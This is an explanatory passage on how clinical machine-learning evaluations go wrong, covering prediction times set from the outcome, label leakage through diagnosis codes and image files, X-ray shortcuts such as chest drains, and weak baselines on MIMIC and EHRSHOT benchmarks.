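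Epic's newer sepsis model does much better on the same kind of test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers moved the cut-off earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. This drop is small, so an early cut-off need not greatly reduce every model's performance. The setting was also easier, since many patients only visited the emergency department and the typical patient without sepsis left within a day. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

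### Counting backwards from the outcome

The Epic model at least ran throughout each stay, as it would on a ward. A worse error is to use the outcome to choose when the model makes its prediction, for example by looking up when each patient died and running the model at the point 24 hours earlier. This is an outcome-dependent prediction time. An outcome-independent prediction time is measured from an event that happens whatever the outcome, such as admission.

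Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, compared the two on MIMIC-III, using a simple linear classifier and 100 random splits of the data. One task was to predict death in hospital, with outcome-dependent examples taken from 24 hours before death or discharge. The other was to predict a low potassium level within 12 hours, with outcome-dependent examples taken from 12 hours before each potassium test. When both training and test data were chosen this way, the AUROC was 0.963 for death and 0.897 for potassium.

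These scores are high because the method selects easy cases. Patients are usually well the day before they go home and very ill the day before they die. Harder cases, such as a patient on the second day who might either recover or die, hardly appear. When Sherman and colleagues tested the same models on data with prediction times chosen independently of the outcome, the models performed significantly worse.

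The choice of training data also affected performance. On realistic test sets, models trained on times chosen independently of the outcome scored 0.882 for death and 0.829 for potassium, compared with 0.831 and 0.740 for models trained on times counted back from the outcome. Researchers who train on convenient examples therefore get a model that performs worse in use, as well as a misleading score.

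Ward staff cannot use a prediction time that is counted back from the outcome. To make the prediction 24 hours before death, a nurse would need to know that the patient will die in 24 hours, which is what the model is supposed to find out. For a patient who will survive, the nurse would need to count back from a discharge that staff have not yet decided on. Claims that a model "detects sepsis 12 hours in advance" have the same problem if the researchers tested it only at 12 hours before onset. Such a test does not show what the model would do in all the other hours, when most of its alerts would occur.

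This error can also change which method wins, which matters more to researchers than a score inflated equally for every method. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Temporal bias in case-control design* by predicting childbirth from 2015 insurance claims. They trained models on one month of records from three months before a delivery, or before a matched date for people who did not give birth. The models did well on test data of the same kind because the mothers were already pregnant and their claims reflected it. When models had to forecast in January who would give birth that year, performance dropped sharply because many of the mothers had not yet conceived. A recurrent neural network, the more complex model, beat logistic regression on the artificial task but lost to it on the January one.

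Childbirth is a deliberately extreme case, but Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, found something similar with sepsis. They trained and tested five algorithms on 19,976 Danish hospital admissions, defining the prediction time in four ways:

| Algorithm | 12 hours before onset | Every 6 hours | Every 6 hours once organ function worsens | Whenever staff assess the patient |
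|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.906 | 0.566 | 0.593 | 0.719 |
| Random forest | 0.860 | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.742 |
| LightGBM | 0.815 | 0.624 | 0.665 | 0.774 |
| XGBoost | 0.777 | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.779 |
| Logistic regression | 0.752 | 0.703 | 0.684 | 0.735 |

The first four algorithms all combine many decision trees. Their order in the first column, where the prediction time is set relative to the outcome, is reversed in each of the other three columns. A researcher who used only the first column would recommend extra trees, which is the worst of the five algorithms in the other three. The model trained on those examples had also learned to treat high blood oxygen as a sign of sepsis, which is medically wrong.

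The columns also differ in how rare positive examples are. There was one for every 15 negatives in the first set-up and one for every 750 with predictions every six hours, and some algorithms cope badly with such rarity. But the rarity follows from the choice of prediction time, and a hospital would face it too. Pollet and McDermott found that a random choice of outcome may leave a ranking of methods largely intact. The results in these columns suggest that researchers shouldn't expect the same of a careless choice of prediction time.

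### Scoring a model that predicts many times

Even with a realistic starting point, evaluators must still decide how to score a model that makes a new prediction every hour. The intensive care study with the Boston and Berlin patients compared three common strategies. Its main model was a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV to predict sepsis within the next six hours. The Berlin data covered 40,132 stays, 10.3 per cent of them with sepsis.

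| Strategy | What researchers score | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | One prediction per patient, a set number of hours before onset | How early does the record contain a signal? | Requires the time of onset in advance |
| Peak score | Each patient's highest score before onset | Would this patient ever have triggered an alert? | Longer records reach higher peaks by chance |
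| Continuous | Every hourly prediction | If the score is high now, will sepsis follow within six hours? | Includes many easy hours, such as those just before discharge |

On the Berlin patients, the same model reached an AUROC of 0.67 with continuous scoring, about the same with peak scoring, and 0.61 with a fixed horizon of six hours. On the Boston patients, continuous scoring gave 0.84, the fixed horizon gave slightly more, and peak scoring gave less, so no strategy consistently gives the highest AUROC. Logistic regression beat the neural network in only one case, which used the fixed horizon.

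Ending the records of patients without sepsis at matched times lowered the AUROC in the Boston data by 0.14 with the fixed horizon and by 0.06 with continuous scoring. Without matching, the fixed horizon tests patients without sepsis shortly before they leave or reach the seven-day limit, when many are nearly well. Sherman and colleagues found much the same flaw.

The Berlin researchers prefer continuous scoring without matching because it resembles hourly monitoring. That is a reasonable default, but it does not solve the problem that Kamran and colleagues raised. In the Berlin data, the recorded onset of sepsis could fall up to 24 hours after antibiotics began, so some predictions that count as early may have been made after treatment started.

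The choice between scoring stays and scoring individual predictions matters even more for the number of false alarms. Wong and colleagues set Epic's newer model to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases per stay, and between 13 and 26 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. At the same thresholds, only 2 to 4 per cent of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. A hospital planning to put flagged patients on a watchlist needs the per-stay figure, while a nurse who must respond to each alert needs the per-prediction figure.

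A hospital can also count the alarms, which an AUROC does not measure. At a threshold that caught 80 per cent of cases, the intensive care model would have raised 0.55 alarms an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis, or about 13 a day. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours reduced the rate to about three a day.

### When the official onset is already late

All of these strategies measure how early a prediction is relative to a recorded onset time, usually from the Sepsis-3 definition. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in an organ failure score. Researchers can calculate the onset time from a database, but it may not be the moment when a doctor would want to act.

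Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres. The clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that warned exactly six hours before onset, as it was trained to do, would on average be an hour later than the clinicians.

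Eight cases is a small sample, and people who read a case description in a survey may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. Data from Michigan suggest this happens, although that study used different definitions of sepsis. The median antibiotic order there came only 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. If the difference reflects a real delay, a good model could help during those several hours. Researchers would miss that opportunity if they only checked whether alerts came before the official onset.

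### Setting the clock

The first step is to choose a moment that staff can recognise when it arrives, without knowing how the stay will end, such as admission, the morning round or the start of an operation. It need not be a fixed time of day. Sherman and colleagues also tested predictions made whenever a doctor ordered a potassium test, which is legitimate if the model is meant to help at that point. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.829 for predictions made every 12 hours, possibly because doctors order extra tests when they expect the level to have changed.

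The inputs must also be available at the chosen moment. The 2026 paper *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias, mainly because they used information from after the stated prediction time. Seven final models were nominally for use around the time of insertion or admission, but they included how long the catheter stayed in, which is unknown at insertion.

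The next choices are how often the model predicts and how far ahead. Lauritsen and colleagues give the example of asking on a round whether a patient will need medical attention the following day, which calls for a 12-hour gap before the outcome window opens. For repeated predictions, the specification should also state how long later alerts are suppressed after one fires, and whether each patient or each prediction counts equally. Weighting also matters in training. Sherman and colleagues' model for predicting death improved from 0.882 to 0.900 when they drew the same number of training examples from every patient, because long stays no longer dominated the training data.

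The last step is to score only predictions that someone could still use, which depends on the decision being made. A warning meant to prompt antibiotics is useless once the patient is receiving them, but a prediction made at that point could still help staff decide who needs intensive care. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a 2025 guide, gives the extreme example of a model that predicts death as staff disconnect a ventilator at the family's request. It recommends counting a move to palliative care as part of the outcome, which puts the event closer to the time of the decision.

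Records rarely show when a doctor first suspected something, so researchers need a stand-in for that moment. Yang, Jiao and colleagues suggest choosing one in advance, such as the first relevant test order or the first note of concern, and repeating the analysis with alternatives. A culture order is easy to date but may be routine, while a note is closer to the doctor's thinking but often late. Researchers should apply the same stopping rule to everyone, including patients who turn out not to have sepsis. One way is to compare all patients whom nobody has yet tested or treated at hour 6, then again at hour 12, and so on, so that everyone in each comparison has been in hospital equally long.

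An evaluation should count patients as missed if the model's prediction came too late. Epic advises against relying on the newer model in the first hour until a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. This exclusion removed 30.1 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The model detected 60 per cent of the remaining cases, or about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases if the excluded ones count as misses.

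## Checking labels and inputs for information that gives the answer away

A model can make its prediction at the right moment and still score well without the skill the task is meant to test. One cause is label leakage, in which the inputs reveal the outcome through information that staff would not have, or would already know, when they used the model. Another is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the outcome in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken. Repeating the experiment on the same data exposes neither problem, because the leak or shortcut is still there and produces the same high score.

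### Predicting death from the discharge paperwork

Diagnosis codes are tempting inputs because nearly every hospital record has them in a standard form. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much these codes reveal about whether a patient died in hospital. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, of which 8,417 (2.0 per cent) ended in death, to train and test three kinds of model. The models' only inputs were the codes assigned to the same admission. The test set contained later admissions, from patients who did not appear in the training data.

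Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, XGBoost 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. All three outperformed published models that used the same database and far more of each patient's record.

The codes work so well because professional coders assign them from the signed notes after discharge. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. On the first day, staff could have recorded only the pain, but the final list of codes includes the cardiac arrest.

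The strongest inputs were of this kind. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113, and a code for a palliative care encounter by 98. The other two models relied heavily on codes for palliative care, a do-not-resuscitate order and acute respiratory failure. Like the orders for comfort measures at the same hospital, a palliative care code often records a decision that staff made because they expected the patient to die.

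Some leaks are harder to spot. A clinician who removed only the codes for obviously fatal conditions would have kept the one for a superficial injury to the cornea, which was XGBoost's 17th most important input. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that coders list such minor problems when a patient has nothing worse, so the code indicates a stable patient. This is a guess, since the importance measure does not show whether an input raises or lowers the predicted risk.

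To see how common the practice is, the team went through papers on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV in order of citations per year until they had 100 prediction studies. Of these, 92 predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2 per cent) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, which the documentation of both databases warns against.

The count does not show how much those 37 studies overstated their results. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun them, and removing the codes would hurt a model that used only a handful for chronic diseases less than one that used them all. They also did not train a comparison model on codes from earlier admissions, which would have shown how much of the 0.97 came from hindsight and how much from knowing that a patient had, say, cancer.

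### Which codes a model may use

A patient who had diabetes at the last visit still has it at this one, and staff know about it on arrival. The safest rule is therefore to use only diagnosis codes from previous admissions. Ramadan and colleagues add that hospitals may edit codes during disputes with insurers, so researchers should check that the codes existed in that form at prediction time.

This rule discards some legitimate information. A patient on a first visit has no earlier codes, and a broken leg that doctors know about within the hour appears only among the new codes. Some hospitals could recover such diagnoses from the problem list, which doctors update during a stay, if its entries are timestamped, but MIMIC doesn't include that list.

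Hospitals also flag whether each coded condition was present on admission, but keeping only the flagged conditions can still give a model information that doctors didn't have at admission. Coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes, so a tumour that doctors discovered on day five can be flagged as present on admission.

Ramadan and colleagues recommend using storage time, the moment when the record system saved an entry, to decide whether a model could have used it. If a nurse draws blood at six and the laboratory's result reaches the record at nine, a model that runs at eight cannot use the result, regardless of the entry's timestamp. They also want each paper to state where every class of input comes from and when staff would know it. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* points out that a hospital that deploys a model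 has to rerun the same extraction on live records. A simple way to settle arguments about an input may therefore be to ask the hospital's data engineers whether they could supply it at the prediction time.

### Why banning future data is not enough

All these precautions enforce the "no time machine" rule, which forbids using information from after the prediction time. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that this rule alone is not enough to avoid leakage.

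Older information can give the answer away too. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes datasets in which most positive cases come from one source and most negative cases from another. If staff number the patients source by source, the patient number predicts the disease. Treatments are a more common problem, as with the antibiotic orders used as inputs to the Epic sepsis score. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticised a model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year. Its inputs included drugs for high blood pressure, and a doctor who prescribes those usually knows about the condition already.

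The framework asks designers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of their predictions, which can be put as questions about any suspicious input:

- **Cadence: when and how often does the model predict?** How long a urinary catheter stays in is a leak in a model meant for the day of insertion. In a model that recalculates the risk of infection every morning, the days so far are a known and sensible input.
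- **Perspective: who will read the prediction, and what do they know?** An antibiotic order is no news to the doctor who wrote it, but it may be to an infection team that watches every ward.
- **Applicability: which patients is the prediction for?** An earlier diagnosis of angina is a fair input in a clinic for heart patients and a giveaway in a programme that screens people who do not know they are ill.

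An input can therefore be legitimate in one task and a leak in another, and under the framework, some leakage is appropriate in practice.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on 442,067 responses to an American health survey to identify people who had ever had a heart attack. With all 39 inputs, the AUROCs ranged from 0.891 to 0.893, close to the figure that dozens of earlier papers had reported. When the team removed two inputs, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, every model's AUROC fell by about 0.05, and the AUPRC fell from roughly 0.42 to 0.26.

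The order of the models was nearly the same with and without the leak. The same two tied for first, the same one came last, and the ten were never more than 0.005 apart. The leak greatly exaggerated how well a survey could screen for heart disease, but a researcher choosing an algorithm would have concluded either way that the choice makes little difference.

Leakage can also hide differences between methods by pushing every score close to the maximum. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) compared several models with and without the disease's defining tests among the inputs. Without them, accuracy ranged from 92.5 per cent for AdaBoost to 97.5 per cent for LightGBM. With them, every model scored between 98.75 and 100 per cent and had a perfect AUROC. These accuracies are all multiples of 1.25, as they would be with 80 test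 patients, so even the gap without those tests may amount to four people. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* notes that such models can still automate the classification of patients who already have the disease, but that their scores are not evidence of early prediction.

### When the diagnosis code is the answer

Diagnosis codes cause a different problem when researchers use them as the correct answers, as Harutyunyan and colleagues did for the 25 conditions in their phenotyping task, because the codes may be wrong. For some conditions, such as acute kidney injury, anaemia or high potassium, researchers can check the codes against laboratory results.

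Diagnostic codes identified on average only 20 per cent of the admissions in which a laboratory result showed the condition, across seven conditions at a children's hospital in Toronto and at Stanford's children's and adult hospitals. By contrast, about 98 per cent of admissions without the condition had no code for it. Hospitals also code differently. The odds that a child's record contained the relevant code were 2.2 times as high at Stanford as in Toronto for a shortage of neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) and 18.4 times as high for high potassium. The laboratory results differed much less between the two hospitals.

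Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have high potassium. At the average rates, 20 of those 100 get the code, and so do about 14 of the other 900. A perfect detector flags exactly the 100 patients with high potassium, but scored against the codes it has a positive predictive value of 20 per cent, a sensitivity of 59 per cent (20 of 34) and an AUROC of about 0.75. A detector that is worse at identifying high potassium could score higher if it had learned which wards code thoroughly.

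Laboratory definitions also depend on local practice. The Toronto hospital tested children less often than Stanford did, and a condition that nobody tests for leaves no result. Reference ranges vary too, so a platelet count that is abnormal at one hospital may be normal at another. For labels that depend on what staff do, *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends publishing the code that defines the label and repeating the analysis with other definitions, such as a definition of sepsis that ignores antibiotics. If the results are similar across definitions, they probably do not depend on one hospital's habits.

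### Shortcuts in medical images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups announced models that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. Researchers at the University of Washington's Allen School were suspicious because a model could succeed by recognising which collection an image came from. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so positive and negative images tended to come from different collections (Allen School, 2021).

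DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested this suspicion in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They built a model representative of those in dozens of papers and varied it slightly to produce hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models did worse on images from new sources. When the team examined which parts of the images drove the predictions, they found the models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. An external test would not always have revealed this because, as DeGrave and colleagues point out, a shortcut may work just as well in a new hospital, for instance one that also uses a particular machine for its sickest patients.

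Collapsed lungs are the other well-known case. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model that has learned to find drains will identify patients whom someone has already diagnosed and treated. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) described this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a single label covers several kinds of case, and a good overall score can conceal poor results on one of them. Their network reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains but 0.770 on images without drains, which come from the patients who need a detector. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite this comparison in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*.

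Better training can largely prevent the problem. Seah and colleagues (2021), who included Oakden-Rayner, tested a comprehensively trained detector of collapsed lungs on several clinically important subgroups. They had decided that a drop in AUROC of more than 0.05 would matter, and found no such drop in any subgroup. The detector's overall AUROC was 0.981 for ordinary collapsed lungs and 0.997 for the more dangerous tension type.

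Newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short phrase. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested how well six of these models detect collapsed lungs. Five did better when the patients had chest drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 in AUPRC adjusted for how common the condition is. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had scored no better than chance on collapsed lungs in another dataset, so its performance had little room to drop in patients without drains.

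Pedersen and colleagues examined one of the six, MedCLIP, more closely by training linear probes on its frozen image encoder. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner's team had found. The smaller gap offers limited reassurance, partly because some images were in the wrong group. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, they found drains in three that supposedly had none, and such errors blur the two groups. They also appear to have divided the images without a collapsed lung in the same way, so each AUROC compares images that all have drains or all lack them, and the presence of a drain can't help the model identify collapsed lungs. A harder test would compare patients who have collapsed lungs but no drains with patients who have drains but no collapsed lung, because a model that relies on drains would rank those pairs the wrong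 way round.

An image file can reveal the label even to a classifier that is shown no anatomy. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) tested simple classifiers of this kind on six public collections of mammograms. In a collection from King Abdulaziz University, a classifier given only the dimensions of each image separated suspicious breasts from normal ones with an AUROC of 1.00 in the team's own copy and 0.979 in a public one. No image size occurred in both groups. After every image was resized to the same square, a routine step that should remove the problem, differences in texture still gave an AUROC of 0.847.

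The team had been setting up a comparison of quantum and classical methods on these images. They would have expected every method to score close to 1, which would have made the comparison worthless. Three of the six collections failed at least one test. The other three passed, but the team ran only one or two tests on each.

### Checks that anyone can run

None of the following checks requires a new model or a second hospital, and most take an afternoon once the data are ready.

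| Check | How to run it | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier inputs only | Rebuild every input from entries saved by the prediction time | The score drops sharply | Early orders and notes that reflect a doctor's suspicion |
| One suspicious input | Train a simple model on that input alone | It predicts the outcome well | Inputs that leak only in combination |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the outcomes at random and rerun everything | The score stays above 0.5 | Inputs that leak the real outcome |
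| Diseased region removed | Black out the organ and test again | The score stays high | Shortcuts inside the organ |
| Results by subgroup | Score treated and untreated patients separately | A large gap | Subgroups that nobody has labelled |

The first check needs extra care with clinical notes. *From Sentiment to Signal* warns that phrases about comfort care or family meetings follow a decision staff have already made. It recommends checking when each note was written, and repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of every admission and again without the last 48. But the last two days before a death may also contain the most useful warnings, which these repeat analyses would leave out.

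Before testing a single suspicious input, researchers should decide what result would make them stop. Toufah and colleagues set the threshold at an AUROC of 0.60 and used a classifier with default settings, so that nobody could accuse them of tuning it to find a problem. They exempted age and similar characteristics because older patients do have more cancer. The equivalent for hospital records would be to train one model on the palliative care code alone and another on only the number of tests doctors ordered.

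Passing planned tests doesn't guarantee that a dataset is free of information that gives the answer away. One part of a Chinese mammography collection passed the team's planned tests of image size and texture, but the team then found that the serial number in the patient identifier predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.99. This suggests that benign and malignant cases entered the collection in separate batches. A model that reads images never receives the serial number, so the result doesn't show that any model would use a shortcut, but anything else that changed between batches, such as a scanner setting, might be visible in the images.

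Shuffling the labels can reveal mistakes in the procedure, but not inputs that give the answer away. Suppose researchers use all their patients to select the 20 inputs that best match the outcome, and only then set some patients aside for testing. A few of those inputs will match by luck, in the test patients as well. After shuffling, inputs can match the outcome only by luck, so an average score above 0.5 over many shuffles reveals the mistake. Giving all of a patient's records the same random label also exposes patients who appear in both training and test data, because the model can recognise them and repeat the label. However, the models that Ramadan and colleagues trained would have passed this test, because shuffling breaks the link between a brain-death code and death. DSSG's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020) links to a small program for randomising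 data.

Sourget and colleagues cite earlier work in which some chest X-ray models still classified images well with the lungs blacked out, which suggests that the models relied on information elsewhere in the image. The shape of the blacked-out area can also reveal a diagnosis, because an enlarged heart changes the outline of the lungs. A plain rectangle is therefore safer than a mask that follows the organ.

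A performance gap between subgroups does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because some images are harder for everyone. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* reports results for patients with and without medical devices on their X-rays. In one arm of the study, doctors reading without software found 90.2 per cent of lung opacities in patients without devices and 78.4 per cent in patients with them. The software on its own found 96.7 and 100 per cent, respectively. Comparing a model's gap with that of human readers on the same images helps show whether the gap comes from harder images or from a shortcut.

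Subgroup checks are difficult mainly because public datasets seldom record the subgroup. CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, has no labels for drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a workaround in which researchers trained a second network to detect drains and discarded every image it could not classify confidently. That network had an AUROC of only 0.84 on a test set of 60 images, so some of its labels must be wrong. For an evaluation, it is probably better to have someone label the drains in a few hundred test images by hand.

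## Choosing what the new method has to beat

Even when a task has a realistic prediction time and clean inputs, a new method can look better than it is if the baseline it has to beat is weak. Every method has settings that researchers fix before training, such as the number of trees in a tree-based model or the size of a neural network. Researchers tune a method by trying several settings, scoring each on validation data and keeping the best. A group that has worked on its own method for a year has usually tuned it thoroughly, but it may spend only an afternoon on the baseline and leave the settings at their defaults.

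A suspiciously low score for an old method is easier to notice on a shared benchmark, because other groups have already published their best scores on it. On a task invented for one paper, nobody else has tuned the old method, so its only score comes from the people who hope to beat it. That score can be too low even if they are honest.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how much a new method appears to gain. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) compares a foundation model, a large model pretrained on many records for reuse on many tasks, with XGBoost and LightGBM. These two standard programs use gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. On lung cancer in American patients, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.705, LightGBM 0.873 and the foundation model 0.914. The foundation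 model's gain is therefore 0.21 over XGBoost but only 0.04 over LightGBM. The two programs are so alike that the gap between them probably comes from their settings. On breast cancer, XGBoost scored 0.896 and LightGBM 0.899, so a baseline that works well on one task may still be badly set up for another.

### Three years of flat scores

The best-documented case covers only papers published between 2017 and September 2020. Bellamy and colleagues examined the 19 papers that had used the MIMIC-III benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues exactly as published. These and the original paper contained 210 models. For each of the four tasks, Bellamy's team plotted each paper's best score against the paper's date and fitted a straight line. None of the four slopes differed significantly from zero.

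They also averaged the published scores of the most common types of model. The LSTM and the GRU are neural networks that read a record in time order and carry information from one step to the next. SAnD instead uses attention, which lets a network weigh all time steps against each other.

| Task (score) | Logistic regression | LSTM | GRU | SAnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.834 | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
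| Length of stay (kappa) | 0.385 | 0.439 | 0.386 | 0.415 |
| Phenotyping (macro-AUROC) | 0.738 | 0.770 | 0.767 | 0.768 |
| Decompensation (AUROC) | 0.870 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.895 |

No neural network was significantly better than logistic regression, a method decades older, at predicting death or length of stay. The networks did better on phenotyping and decompensation, by about 0.03. Researchers attempted death prediction most often, although their networks had no demonstrable advantage on that task.

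This doesn't prove that logistic regression predicts death as well as a neural network. The test compared averages over a handful of papers, and the standard error of the logistic regression average was 0.013, nearly as large as the gap. The standard error is that large partly because different groups got noticeably different scores from logistic regression on nominally the same task, presumably because they used different inputs or took different amounts of care. A paper that compared its new method with one of the weaker logistic regressions could therefore show a clear advance that would nearly vanish against a more careful one.

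Some of the 19 papers also aimed to make models easier to interpret, or better at expressing uncertainty, without losing accuracy, so a flat line would be a success for them.

Bellamy and colleagues add that nobody knows the best achievable score on such tasks. In medical imaging, a trained doctor can read the same picture, so the best achievable score is at least as good as the doctor's. Nobody has comparable skill at predicting from 48 hours of measurements who will die in hospital. The remaining errors might come from poor methods or from events that no one could foresee from those data. The best achievable score may also change as treatment changes. An AUROC of 0.85 that has not improved for three years could therefore mean that progress has stalled or that methods are already close to the best achievable score, and a strong baseline is the only reference point available.

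### Old methods on rebuilt data

Simple methods did even better in the attempt, mentioned earlier, to re-create 28 studies that predicted death from MIMIC data, though partly for the wrong reasons. *Reproducibility in critical care* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2017) describes the work. Only three of the studies had public code, so the team rebuilt each group of patients from the written description, for 38 experiments in all. They then trained logistic regression and gradient boosting, without tuning, on simple summaries such as the first, last, lowest and highest value of each vital sign and the first and last laboratory results. Gradient boosting matched or beat the best published score in 82 per cent of cases, and logistic regression did so in 64 per cent.

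Johnson and colleagues warn that differences between the original and rebuilt patient groups confound this comparison, and their tables suggest that many of these differences favoured the simple models. In one study of death within 30 days of leaving hospital, the published death rate was 3.2 per cent, but the rate in the rebuilt data was 16.9 per cent. The original study had probably excluded patients who died in hospital, but did not report this. With those patients included, logistic regression scored 0.845 against the published 0.761, but the prediction task was different and probably easier.

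The MIMIC-III benchmark shows the same problem. Johnson and colleagues list its published AUROC for death in hospital as 0.863 and that of their own logistic regression as 0.929. Their version has 45,493 stays, but the benchmark requires at least 48 hours in intensive care, which leaves only 21,139. Their version evidently included shorter stays, for which the first 48 hours of data run up to the patient's death or departure. On the benchmark's own patients, the logistic regressions that Bellamy and colleagues collected had an average AUROC of 0.834.

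Four of the 38 experiments allow a cleaner comparison because they used a fixed set of 4,000 patients from a public competition in 2012. The published AUROCs were 0.818, 0.842, 0.846 and 0.860, the last from Johnson's own competition entry. Untuned gradient boosting scored 0.846, which matched or beat three of them. Logistic regression scored 0.827 and beat one. Four experiments are few, but they suggest that the 82 per cent figure is more accurate than the 64 per cent figure. An untuned tree-based model with sensible inputs was hard to beat, while plain logistic regression was a weaker baseline than the headline figure implies.

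In many of the 28 studies, the main aim was to group patients or summarise their condition, and predicting death was only a quick check that the summary was sensible. This is a typical ad hoc task, so it is unsurprising that nobody put much effort into the baseline. Johnson and colleagues think that careful data extraction is a useful way to improve a model and that descriptions of the algorithm often overshadow it. But they accept that, because many of the studies had other aims, the results are limited evidence that extraction is critical to performance.

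### A pretrained model and its comparison set

Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique*, took baselines more seriously than most. They trained an encoder, CLMBR, on records from a Stanford database of 3.4 million patients to predict the codes for a patient's next day of care from all the days before. They then used its output to predict death in hospital, a long stay, transfer to intensive care, readmission within 30 days and an abnormal result on HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes.

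The main baseline was a count of how often each code appeared in the patient's record. Steinberg and colleagues tried four versions, with and without separate counts for different periods, and with and without adding the broader category of each code. They also tested two older ways of learning representations and a neural network trained from scratch on each task. They trained both logistic regression and gradient boosting on every representation and tuned them separately for each outcome.

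CLMBR came first on all five tasks, with a mean relative improvement in AUROC of 3.5 per cent over counts. The absolute gains were 0.018, 0.009, 0.045, 0.005 and 0.056, an average of 0.027. About three quarters of the total gain came from two tasks, intensive-care transfer and HbA1c. With very little training data, the mean relative improvement rose to 19 per cent. The smallest samples had 100 examples, ten of them positive.

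Using a weaker classifier for the baseline would have changed the result by more than 3.5 per cent. On the counts, gradient boosting beat logistic regression by between 4 per cent (readmission) and 20.7 per cent (death in hospital). Comparing CLMBR only with logistic regression on counts could therefore have made the improvement from the same encoder look much larger. Steinberg and colleagues suggest that the choice of baseline explains some of the disagreement in earlier papers about how much neural networks help.

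None of the models in the comparison, including CLMBR, received laboratory test results, only a record that the tests had been ordered. The comparison was fair, but a hospital that wanted to predict an abnormal HbA1c would surely use the patient's earlier blood sugar results. CLMBR's gain on this task, the largest of the five, might shrink against a baseline that had them.

### What later comparisons found

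CLMBR became a standard reference when Stanford researchers released a version of it with the EHRSHOT benchmark. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reproduces scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. On three outcomes of hospital stays, CLMBR averaged 0.824 and gradient boosting on counts averaged 0.774. On new diagnoses, CLMBR scored 0.707, below gradient boosting at 0.719 and logistic regression at 0.749.

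Better inputs then made count-based models stronger. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) grouped the diagnosis and drug codes in EHRSHOT into 388 broad categories and counted each category separately for the past year and for all earlier records. They fed the counts to LightGBM and to TabPFN, a model pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Evaluated on each patient's first prediction, the count-based models had a higher AUROC than CLMBR on seven of eight tasks, including pancreatic cancer (0.917 against 0.859). Grouping the codes improved the count-based models on every task.

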